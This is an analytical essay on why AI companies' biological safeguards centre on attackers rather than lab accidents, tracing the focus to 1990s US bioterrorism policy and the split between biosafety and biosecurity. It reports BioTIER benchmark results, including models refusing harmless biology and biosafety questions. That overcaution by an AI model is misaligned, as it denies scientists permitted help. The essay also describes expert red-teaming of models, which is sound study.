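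According to Marshall and colleagues, Google DeepMind applied precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it placed both below its critical level for weapons risk. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards changed after its release. When they first tested it, every refusal came from the model itself, but by July 2026 nearly all came from a filter in the service they used to access the model.

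The history supports the idea that available tools shape what companies do. When Anthropic became more worried, it extended a control it already had, which placed a heavy burden on biologists. But it gives different reasons for caring about biology. In 2025 it cited the severity of a successful attack and the falling cost of equipment and synthetic DNA. In February 2026 it said the threat was a higher priority because robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build, which is nearly the opposite of choosing a problem because it is easy.

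Anthropic's reasons for concentrating on chemical and biological weapons come closer to an argument from tractability. It reasons that a lack of knowledge holds back the makers of these weapons more than the makers of nuclear and radiological ones, who mainly lack materials. Where knowledge is the obstacle, an AI model's answers can do more harm, so withholding them can prevent more. By the same reasoning, a developer would give low priority to accidents caused by a torn glove or a faulty air filter, but not to those caused by someone attempting an experiment beyond their skill.

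### Measuring refusals in both directions

A developer can fail by answering dangerous questions (under-refusal) or by declining harmless ones (over-refusal). Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built BioTIER to measure both. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
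| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology, including harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, without trying to get around the safeguards. For ordinary users, they counted a refusal as correct for prompts in the upper two tiers and an answer as correct for prompts in the lowest. They retested four models on 2 July 2026.

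| Model | Upper-tier prompts refused, first test | Upper-tier prompts refused, July | Harmless prompts answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | – | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (open weights) | 47.1% | – | About 98% or more |
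| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open weights) | 5.6% | – | About 98% or more |

The models that refused dangerous prompts most often also refused harmless ones most often. But this trade-off isn't fixed. Between the two tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 percentage points on the upper tiers, while its score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period, so a published score can soon be out of date.

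BioTIER probably understates how much refusals hinder scientists. It counts a refusal of a working virologist's dual-use question as correct, even though Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get an answer. Wrong refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were concentrated among harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, a group that includes questions about biosafety. A safeguard against attackers could make an accident slightly more likely if it leads a model to refuse to explain how to handle a pathogen safely.

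The results also suggest that refusals give a company little control over misuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers, and no open-weight model refused even half of them. An attacker who gets a refusal from Claude can ask another model. The better-protected models may still be the most important to protect, since open models remain somewhat less capable. BioTIER also records only whether a model provided the requested information, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone in a laboratory. Even so, a company that takes the threat seriously has good reason to look for controls beyond its own product.

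### The letter on synthetic DNA

In June 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed an open letter asking American legislators for such a control. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, helped to organise, calls for mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and on orders for the machines that make them. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

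Under the proposal, suppliers would check each order against a list of worrying sequences and confirm that the customer was legitimate before shipping. They would also keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous organism to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious. The signatories called the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed", but argued that screening was worthwhile whatever one thought about AI.

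AI developers do not make DNA, so they were asking Congress to regulate a different industry. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument, that companies concentrate on misuse because they can control only their own products. They could ask Congress to regulate laboratories in the same way.

The letter asks only for screening and records, not for changes to laboratory practice. The records might help investigators trace an accident involving a synthesised organism, but the signatories presented them as a way to deter and investigate misuse. Anthropic's 2025 proposals for reducing biological risk covered information sharing, transparency, model safeguards, government testing and DNA screening, but did not mention laboratory practice.

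The companies may have pressed for laboratory safety outside these two documents, and a letter with a single purpose would naturally leave out the subject. Still, two of the letter's signatories could have raised it. Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels are co-founders of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of dangerous pathogen research.

A broader version of the tractability argument fits the letter better. Perhaps companies support whatever measures look achievable, whether or not they involve their own products. The letter's supporters described screening in those terms. Josh Wentzel, one of the foundation's fellows, told Fortune (2026) that it was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". In Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the signatory Ben Brooks calls it "an important and tractable issue".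 Christine Wormuth, leader of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called screening practical and effective.

Screening has practical advantages over laboratory regulation. Orders pass through a limited number of suppliers, while laboratories are far more numerous and varied. Many of the largest suppliers already check orders voluntarily, and several of their executives signed the letter. A federal bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was before Congress, though Fortune reported that it was moving slowly. California was considering its own bill, and one signatory, writing in The Scientist, argued for a single federal standard because differing state rules would be easy to avoid. Stricter laboratory rules would also apply to scientists who are the AI companies' customers, and in at least one case to an AI company itself.

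Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that it now has a biology laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company says that human scientists do all the laboratory work, at the two lowest biosafety levels and without pathogens that can infect people. The article adds that the announcement describes no outside oversight. Having a laboratory gives Anthropic no authority over other laboratories, but it means that the company has to deal with laboratory safety in its own work and could speak about it from experience.

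Even so, difficulty doesn't fully explain the omission, because some laboratory measures would be about as concrete as DNA screening. Congress could, for instance, require privately funded laboratories to report serious accidents, which would close part of the gap in American rules without detailed inspections. Companies would have much less reason to consider asking for this if they thought attackers were the main danger than if they wanted to reduce biological risk from every source. Their choice of what to ask for therefore probably reflects their view of the threat as well as of what is achievable.

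Screening was an easy request to make in 2026 partly because other people had spent years worrying about deliberate attacks. In 2009, DNA suppliers formed a consortium to develop voluntary safeguards, and according to the Foundation for American Innovation letter, scientists and governments had recognised the case for screening for decades. By the time AI executives took it up, screening already had an industry body, experienced advocates and draft legislation.

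## The argument that the focus was inherited from 1990s US bioterrorism policy

In the 1970s, the scientists and officials who made rules for biology worried more about accidents than attacks. Researchers had learned early in the decade to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, and in February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The organisers largely left weapons out of the discussion. The US National Institutes of Health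 issued guidelines based on the agreement in 1976, and American universities still run biosafety committees under them.

Other people discussed biological weapons at the time, but as a matter for governments. Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency, told Congress in 1974 that without a ban, new biology could be abused to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting, bound states. Few people in Washington then thought of germs as a weapon for terrorists.

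Twenty years later, many saw a terrorist with a pathogen as the standard biological danger. According to the inheritance argument, AI developers and officials adopted this view without asking again whether it was right. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) traces how the view formed, using government documents, memoirs and interviews with nine people who took part.

### How bioterrorism became a national priority

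In the 1980s, American officials who worried about biological weapons were thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, and their suspicions proved right. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been deputy director of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that hid much of a huge, illegal weapons programme. At first, such revelations reinforced the concern with states. In 1993 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax could kill one to three million people. The office was writing about states and barely mentioned terrorists, but other writers later used its estimate to warn about terrorism.

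The Soviet programme had also caused a serious accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When Alibek went public in 1998, ABC television sent a presenter to the city for a programme called *Germ Warfare: Weapons of Terror*, which made the accident part of a story about attackers.

The March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway led officials to associate biological weapons with terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo killed 12 people with sarin, a chemical weapon, but investigators then learned that the cult had also tried to spread anthrax. Paul Pillar, who worked at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, recalled that official interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned after the attack". The month before the attack, President Clinton had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill that put no special emphasis on biological weapons.

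In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of a neo-Nazi organisation, obtained plague bacteria from a private collection using little more than official notepaper and a false account of his laboratory. Congress responded in the counterterrorism law that Clinton signed in April 1996. The law made it a crime to threaten to use a biological weapon, and it began the select-agent system, which includes America's main list of dangerous organisms. The system at first regulated transfers between laboratories, and Congress extended it to possession after 2001.

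The White House was changing its priorities too. Richard Clarke, an official on the National Security Council, and his staff drafted Presidential Decision Directive 39, which Clinton issued in June 1995. The directive made the Public Health Service responsible for planning the medical response to a major terrorist attack. Clarke added a clause that gave the highest priority to dealing with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in terrorists' hands. Some officials found the wording odd, since terrorists mostly used guns and bombs, but by Clarke's account nobody objected. Funding increased slowly, and for fiscal year 1997 Congress authorised $42.6 million to prepare for terrorist attacks with such weapons, out of about $6.7 billion for all counterterrorism.

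Public alarm grew in November 1997. William Cohen, the defense secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the population of Washington. That month, Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus released in New York. His advisers included Richard Danzig, a senior Navy official; Frank Young, who ran emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service; and Bill Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme. All three were already trying to persuade the government to take bioterrorism more seriously.

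In December Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could engineer viruses, and Venter recommended the novel. Clinton read it and asked officials for their opinion. A senior Pentagon official replied that the plot was "theoretically plausible". Donna Shalala, the health secretary, later began her medical journal article *Bioterrorism* (1999) by describing the novel. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror*, which criticised the policy, dated the administration's emphasis on biological defence from when the novel joined the president's reading list. Wright's history suggests that the novel strengthened a concern several officials had held for years.

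In March 1998 Clarke ran a secret exercise for about forty senior officials in which an invented virus, part smallpox and part haemorrhagic fever, spread through California and the Southwest. The exercise did not address whether terrorists could make such a virus. The officials found they had little idea how to respond. In April Clinton met seven outside experts, who then proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years on civilian defence against biological attack.

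Because they feared attacks, the experts also urged research on modified pathogens that nobody was known to have turned into weapons. They acknowledged that the NIH's controls on recombinant DNA did not allow this research. Those controls came out of the Asilomar conference and were meant to prevent accidents.

Presidential Decision Directive 62, issued in May 1998, made Clarke the national coordinator for counterterrorism. The health department's budget for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and about $278 million in 2000. The 2000 budget was about 17 times the 1998 budget, but still only about 3% of the $8.4 billion counterterrorism budget.

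Many people thought the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 proved the warnings right. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked for billions of dollars for Project BioShield, a programme to develop drugs and vaccines against biological attack, and Congress agreed almost unanimously. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an expert with authorised access, rather than a foreign group or a self-taught novice, carried out the only fatal act of bioterrorism known in the United States.

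### Wright's thesis and the dissenters

Wright argues that a small number of officials and scientists constructed the link between terrorists and biological weapons, and that this view prevailed even though well-informed people disputed it. She criticizes the people who raised the alarm for focusing on how badly an attack could hurt an unprepared country and seldom asking who would want to carry one out or be able to. She does not claim that bioterrorism was impossible.

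The record of actual attacks gave much less cause for alarm. Wright cites a study of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving terrorist organisations. Most of those went no further than interest, threats or attempts to acquire an agent, and five involved use or attempted use. The only one known to have harmed anyone was a cult's contamination of salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which killed nobody.

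Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate, appears at almost every stage of her history. He advised the Pentagon, Congress and the White House, produced a special issue of a leading medical journal on biological weapons, and helped choose the seven experts who met Clinton. When Young suggested asking for about $100 million a year, Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. Many official panels reached the same conclusion, but Lederberg sat on several of them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The AI companies' frameworks borrow from one another, so agreement among them is also weaker evidence than it looks.

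The dissenters included some of the country's best-known terrorism specialists. Brian Jenkins, who had directed research on political violence at RAND, said in 1999 that reports of terrorists discussing such weapons might simply reflect "the fact that we are talking more about weapons of mass destruction". In April 1999, Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in a letter that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make, which partly supports Jenkins's view. A reporter found the letter on a computer in Kabul in 2001.

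Pillar, at the CIA, thought the emphasis diverted money from more likely forms of attack. He recalled that emergency exercises always simulated a chemical or biological attack rather than a conventional one. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, pointed out that Aum had failed with biological weapons despite its wealth and trained staff, and concluded that states were the greater danger. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly objected that the government was spending without a sound assessment of the threat.

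Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist and former UN weapons inspector, predicted in 1990 that terrorists would acquire biological weapons fairly soon. But in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Zilinskas (1999) told a congressional subcommittee that deliberately caused disease was "almost insignificant" beside the threat from new and returning natural diseases. He thought the misplaced attention to bioterrorism did little harm, because doctors and health officials respond to an outbreak in the same way until they know its cause. He also expected terrorists' use of advanced biotechnology to become substantially more likely between 2006 and 2010. He rejected the auditors' demand for a proper risk assessment, arguing that nobody could know what the leaders of a terrorist group intended, so any such assessment would rest on assumptions and be worthless.

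Laboratory accidents hardly come up in this dispute. Jenkins and Pillar compared biological attacks with bombs, Leitenberg compared terrorists with states, and Zilinskas compared deliberate disease with natural disease. Even if they were all right, they had not shown that policy neglected accidents. AI developers could draw on this debate for a detailed picture of the attacker, but it contained no considered judgement that accidents mattered less.

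Wright's history also has limits. She openly criticises directing civilian biology towards military ends, and she wrote before the FBI named Ivins. She acknowledges that the attacks of September 2001 undermined Jenkins's argument that terrorists generally avoid mass casualties. Her evidence that alarm went beyond the known facts is strong, but it is a weaker guide to how large the danger was, because a short record with few attacks is little help in estimating the chance of a rare, very severe one.

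### The officials' reply

Clarke answered the critics in *Finding the Right Balance against Bioterrorism* (1999), pointing out that Iraq had used chemical weapons and appeared to be hiding a biological programme, and that Aum had tried to use biological weapons as well as sarin. Some critics argued that the only large biological weapons programme had ended with the Soviet Union, but Clarke replied that almost every country on the State Department's list of sponsors of terrorism had worked on chemical or biological weapons. Clarke reasoned that these countries might supply such weapons to terrorist groups, since they had already armed, trained and funded them.

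Clarke (1998) had made the same argument more forcefully the year before, in a speech titled *America's Fight against Terrorism*. He compared the list of state sponsors of terrorism with the CIA's list of countries holding chemical or biological weapons, and said that all seven sponsors appeared on both. He conceded that Aum's biological weapons had failed.

Much of this was true. The Soviet programme had been enormous, Iraq had made biological weapons before 1991, and Aum had tried to spread anthrax. There was less support for the claim that states would pass such weapons to terrorists. A CIA director declined to tell the Senate that any state was supplying terrorists with materials for them, and in 1998 an expert who thought a transfer plausible told senators there was no public evidence of one. After the 2003 invasion, American forces found no stockpiles in Iraq, the country officials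 had cited most often.

Some people cited the Soviet programme in reply to the sceptics. Prospect's *Biotechnology and terrorism* remarked that anyone who thinks biological weapons impractical must know something that the Soviet Union overlooked. The Soviet example counts against the claim that nobody could use such weapons, but it tells us little about terrorists, because a superpower with a network of secret laboratories could do things that a small group could not.

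In his best argument, Clarke wrote that if the government waited for a specific threat, it would be "too late to do research and development", to buy medicines or to train local authorities. This argument does not depend on how likely an attack is. It is a reasonable case for preparing early against a severe danger, and it applies just as well to a pandemic that begins with an accident.

### From bioterrorism policy to the first AI tests

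The clearest link between this history and AI is the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, was chief of the UN's biological analysis laboratory in Iraq from December 2002 to March 2003, according to MIT News. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement*, told a Senate forum that Anthropic had approached his firm to "red-team" its models, or probe them for dangerous behaviour as an adversary would. The firm wrote several dozen questions covering the path from choosing a biological agent to using it in an attack. It later brought together more than 20 biosecurity experts to help Anthropic decide which scenarios to guard against. Casagrande wanted a broad list so that people would not view AI safety "with a narrow lens". The experts went well beyond conventional weapons, but their list was still one of deliberate misuse.

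Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts. The company's staff and the experts began by defining what kind of information was dangerous and how someone might combine it to cause harm. Anthropic noted that there was already "a wealth of expertise within national security communities" to help build such tests, and that governments were familiar with the area. These remarks are the best direct evidence for the inheritance argument, because they show a young company turning to national security specialists who already had a way to think about biological danger.

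RAND (2024) then ran an experiment with Gryphon in which researchers played malign non-state actors planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Casagrande reported that the teams with a model did better on the operational side of their plans but not significantly better on the science. Because every team played an attacker, the experiment could measure only how much a model helps attackers.

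The same approach then spread to other tests and to the companies' thresholds. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after describing its biology tests. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cited earlier red-teaming by others, including Anthropic's statements, before describing its own test of uplift. By 2025 Anthropic was advertising for a researcher who would draw on biosecurity research to set "thresholds of concern". Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, published in March 2025, reported work with biodefence experts on tasks related to making weapons. Novices with a model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

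Other connections are weaker evidence for the argument. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History* records that D. A. Henderson founded the centre in 1998 to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. According to Wright, the centre received $1 million from the 1999 bioterrorism budget. It now advises governments on AI and biology. This shows that an institution from that period is still involved in policy, but not that it chose any company's thresholds. The centre's staff have also widened their interests to severe pandemics in general.

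RAND's history is also a reason to doubt that institutions simply pass down their conclusions. Jeffrey Simon wrote an influential early warning about bioterrorism as a RAND contractor, but Jenkins and Bruce Hoffman, two of the leading sceptics, made their careers there.

The role of funders is less clear. Coefficient Giving has made large grants to both RAND and the Johns Hopkins centre, but the grants do not show who decided that tests should concentrate on attackers. The funder's biosecurity staff also have a separate reason for that emphasis, since Snyder-Beattie argues from the risk of extreme catastrophe, not from Aum or Iraq.

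Some similarities between the two periods may be coincidental. Clarke's exercise measured how unprepared the government was, and AI companies measure how much a model could help an attacker, but neither measures how many people want to attack. The companies could have inherited this omission or arrived at it independently, because they can test their own models but not the intentions of strangers. Zilinskas's reason for distrusting risk assessments applies to both periods.

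Expertise does not fully explain the choice of subject either. CSIS's *Rocco Casagrande*, a short profile, credits him with work on both the safety and the security risks of biological research, and Gryphon's study of pandemic pathogens had found the two risks about equally serious. The firm was therefore unusually well qualified to study how a model might contribute to an accident, but Anthropic hired it to look for misuse. Anthropic's earlier view of the danger, or the ease of presenting it to governments as a national security problem, probably mattered more than anything its consultants had inherited.

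If US bioterrorism policy shaped the focus on misuse, rules written outside the United States should focus less on attackers. The EU's Code of Practice fits this to a degree, since it mentions accidents, but it draws partly on American companies' frameworks, so it is only a rough test.

### Why an inherited view can still be correct

Even if officials in the 1990s exaggerated the danger from terrorists and AI developers copied them, attackers could still be the main danger today. The history is a reason to give less weight to the agreement among companies and governments, but it does not weaken the reasons people now give for emphasizing misuse, such as an attacker's ability to choose the agent and the place of release.

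AI may have made the inherited view more accurate than it was when officials adopted it. The sceptics' most durable argument was that biological weapons were too difficult for small groups. Jenkins stressed the technical obstacles, Leitenberg pointed to Aum's failures, and in 1999 the General Accounting Office described "extraordinary technical and operational challenges" for terrorists without a state's help. AI developers fear their models will lower these obstacles, which are at least partly matters of knowledge and skill. Someone who sided with the sceptics in 1999 could therefore worry about novices with a capable model now without contradicting their earlier view.

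People who forecast an imminent biological attack because of new technology have been wrong before. In 1995 Patrick told officials that the question was not whether terrorists would use biological weapons but when and where, and others repeated the line for years. Apart from the anthrax letters, the large attacks they expected did not come. Preparation may have prevented some, and a danger can be real for decades without producing a catastrophe, but the record is still a reason for caution.

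## How biosafety and biosecurity became separate professions

When the United States began spending heavily on bioterrorism in the late 1990s, it already had a profession devoted to preventing laboratory accidents. The people who shaped the new policy came mostly from counterterrorism, defence and public health. This division may help explain why AI policy rarely covers accidents. If AI developers and officials mainly consult people who study attacks, they will hear less about accidents caused by torn gloves or failed air filters.

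Biosafety and biosecurity started out together. In 1955 safety staff from the US Army's biological weapons laboratories met at Camp Detrick in Maryland to compare ways of protecting workers who grew anthrax in bulk. Only people with security clearances could attend the early meetings, which grew into the main professional association for biosafety, now called ABSA International. President Nixon ended the offensive weapons programme in 1969. After the NIH guidelines of 1976, universities needed their own safety staff, and biosafety became a largely civilian job.

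### What the two kinds of specialist do

In *Making of a Biosafety Officer*, Gillum (2023) recalls 28 years of laboratory fires, spills, needle injuries, accidental releases and missing stock. Between emergencies, biosafety officers inspect laboratories, train staff and advise scientists on the precautions an experiment needs. Much of their knowledge is specific to their workplace. At the University of New Hampshire, Gillum had learned how the steam pipes connected to the autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment and waste, so he could shut off the steam quickly when a pipe burst.

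Gillum estimates that the United States has only a few thousand biosafety officers. The job has no standard degree, and most people learn it at work. ABSA International offers two voluntary credentials. According to its *Credentialing Evaluation* (2023), a Registered Biosafety Professional needs relevant education or training and about five years' experience, or an equivalent combination. A Certified Biological Safety Professional must have taken a course in microbiology or molecular biology and passed an exam. ABSA International dates the exam to 1997.

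*Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals* (Tran, 2025) compared five surveys of American biosafety staff. Between 2013 and 2024, the share with a doctorate rose from 27% to 50%, and more than half of the 2024 respondents worked at universities. But in 2023, 39% spent a quarter or less of their working time on biosafety, up from about 25% ten years earlier. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures are approximate.

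Biosecurity specialists have no comparable shared job. Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, assigns attacks on the public to police and emergency responders, the protection of troops to the military, and accidental releases to laboratory directors. He thinks the distinctions matter because Congress funds specific problems and unclear terms waste money. Intelligence analysts who track weapons programmes and think-tank researchers who propose policy also work on biosecurity.

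Training for biosecurity work developed later. In 2019, *Building Capacity for Cyberbiosecurity Training* described biosecurity as still "inadequately defined" as a field of practice and found only one standardised credential in it, offered by the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA). IFBA's *Certification of Biorisk Management Professionals* (2023) still lists biosecurity as one subject alongside waste management and the use of safety cabinets.

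The two groups also learn from different kinds of evidence. A biosafety officer at a large university sees small failures regularly and can change a procedure after each one. A bioterrorism analyst may go a whole career without seeing an attack, so has to rely on intelligence, history and imagined scenarios. In AI companies' early biology tests, experts played attackers, a method much more like the analyst's than the officer's.

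### Which laboratories the American rules cover

The two main sets of American rules reflect the same history. The NIH Guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA at institutions that receive NIH money. The Federal Select Agent Program, which grew out of the 1996 counterterrorism law, regulates anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin, regardless of who funds the work. It requires background checks, secure storage and accurate inventories, as well as safety measures.

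The Select Agent Program also has stronger legal force. Of the five main American oversight systems that Gillum described in 2023, only the select-agent rules and a workplace standard on blood-borne infections carried penalties. Institutions that broke the NIH Guidelines could lose funding, but not all did. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) likewise states that there is no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties, and describes the programme as a partial exception.

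In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its Guidelines with a broader policy on research involving biological hazards. The table applies the current rules and the proposed policy to four hypothetical cases.

| Laboratory and work | Current NIH Guidelines | Select Agent Program | NIH's 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with NIH money, genetically modifying plague bacteria | Covered | Covered | Covered |
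| The same university, growing the unmodified COVID-19 virus | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Company without NIH money, growing anthrax bacteria | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Company without NIH money, modifying an ordinary seasonal influenza virus | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The company in the last row would still have general duties to protect its workers, and some companies follow the NIH rules voluntarily. But neither of the two main systems would require anyone to review the experiment. Nobody knows how common such cases are. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that it is hard to establish how much privately funded research an expanded system would cover. Officials in Reedley, California, discovered only by chance that a company was storing human pathogens without proper precautions.

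### One person, two jobs

Inside a laboratory, the two professions largely merge. Tran writes that the select-agent rules of 2002 and later policies on dual-use research moved biosafety officers from pure safety work towards security. When the computer staff at New Hampshire did not want to undergo background checks, Gillum learned to reprogram the high-containment laboratory's electronic locks and change their batteries himself.

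Inventories and controlled access serve both safety and security, because officers cannot plan for a spill or notice a theft of an agent that nobody has recorded. In 2002 the new rules led biosafety officers across the country to ask scientists to search their freezers. At the University of New Hampshire they found anthrax, plague and ricin, among other agents, which the university might otherwise never have known it had.

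The same inventory was useful in December 2009, when doctors diagnosed a local woman with anthrax. The Select Agent Program asked the university to check whether anyone had improperly accessed its samples. Gillum and the campus veterinarian counted the vials and found none missing, which helped to rule out both an attack and a laboratory accident. Investigators later traced the infection to animal-hide drums at a drumming event.

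Biosafety and biosecurity have conflicting aims when it comes to publishing accident reports. Detailed reports help laboratories learn from one another's accidents, but a thief may also learn from them which pathogens a building holds and which of its controls failed. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website. At present, people must request reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In the two highest-containment categories, reportable incidents would include inventory and security problems that might affect public health. A university that lost a vial of a dangerous virus could therefore have to publish an account of the loss.

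NIH would allow institutions to remove some details first. That could resolve much of the conflict, since other laboratories need to know how an inventory system failed but rarely need to know which freezer it covered. Institutions may also remove details for reasons unrelated to security. Gillum writes that some biosafety officers withhold information even from colleagues elsewhere because they fear looking incompetent or losing their jobs after bad publicity. NIH proposes letting institutions report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement unless someone had become infected or a pathogen had escaped into the environment.

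### One licence in Canada, one word in Chinese

Canadian law gives both jobs to the same official. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective*, written while the system was being prepared, describes a licence under which each institution names a biological safety officer. The duties it lists include checking licence applications, monitoring compliance, helping to write biosafety and biosecurity procedures, and assisting with investigations. The system came fully into force in 2015 and covers both private and public laboratories, so the influenza company in the table would need a licence if it operated in Canada.

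The World Health Organization also treats the two subjects as connected. Its 2006 guidance on laboratory biosecurity used the term "biorisk" for both accidental and deliberate dangers, and presented good biosafety practice as the basis for security. A 2024 revision added advice on cybersecurity and new technologies, including AI.

Several languages don't distinguish biosafety from biosecurity in everyday use. Spanish speakers commonly use *bioseguridad* for both, German speakers *Biosicherheit*, and Chinese speakers *shengwu anquan*. China's 2021 law under that name covers both laboratory safety and bioterrorism. A shared word may make a joint law easier to imagine, though Canada's law, written in English and French, also joins the two.

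### Attempts to join the fields in the United States

Many American specialists want a single agency for both biosafety and biosecurity. NTI (2025) urged Congress to create one, arguing that the present division among agencies leaves gaps and slows useful research. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from the Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center at Texas A&M University, argues that the agency should be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes biological research, as regulators are in aviation and nuclear power. That would rule out NIH, which funds much of the research whose safety it oversees.

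Gillum has proposed a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. In a reply to him in Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, one scientist who supports the idea complains that American policy oversees a little research heavily and much of the rest lightly. A more modest Senate bill from Rand Paul and Gary Peters would create a board to decide whether agencies may fund certain high-risk research. The board's eight members would include specialists in biosafety and in national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

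A single agency would cost money and take powers from existing departments, which are likely to resist. It might also pay more attention to attacks than to accidents, as national policy has often done since the 1990s. The strongest argument for it is that Congress could give it authority over private laboratories, an authority NIH cannot gain by changing its grant conditions.

In 2026 the government was still working through existing agencies. On 28 July the White House issued a policy that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or enhanced property) and some research abroad. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy bases oversight on the possible consequences of the work instead of a short list of pathogens. Three weeks later NIH published its draft biosafety policy, the result of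 a review it had begun in September 2025.

The draft would bring the two fields somewhat closer. Biosafety committees would have to consider security measures where appropriate, and NIH asked for advice on "any biosecurity challenges". But the required risk assessment still concerns accidental exposure and release. The draft also mentions organisms that scientists create with the help of AI. If no official guidance gave a safe containment level for such an organism, a laboratory under the policy would need approval from both NIH and its own committee before starting work. This biosafety rule for AI-assisted research would bind the laboratory, not the AI developer.

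Several of NIH's proposals match requests that ABSA International (2026) made in March, including wider coverage of unmodified pathogens and lighter review of low-risk work. ABSA also asked for a common framework for assessing risk "regardless of funding source", but NIH can only encourage institutions it does not fund to follow the policy. ABSA opposed requiring biosafety officers to hold credentials, partly because small institutions may not need or be able to afford a certified specialist. One respondent to its survey disagreed and wanted dedicated, credentialed staff whom managers could not overrule after a serious safety failure.

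NIH had planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, but it accepted comments on the draft until 19 October. Institutions would have six months after publication to comply, so the new rules cannot take effect before spring 2027.

### Which profession advises AI developers

There is little evidence about which profession AI companies and government AI institutes hire from. Workshop reports are weaker evidence than staff lists because they show only who some of these organisations meet, but the available reports point towards biosecurity. In February 2025 RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop in Paris on the role of government AI safety institutes, advertised as a discussion between "Biosecurity Experts and AI Model Developers". *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the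 workshop, recommends testing AI tools against misuse scenarios and mentions biosafety only briefly, as a set of norms that technical safeguards could reinforce. Some of the "biosecurity experts" may have had laboratory safety experience, since people often use "biosecurity" loosely.

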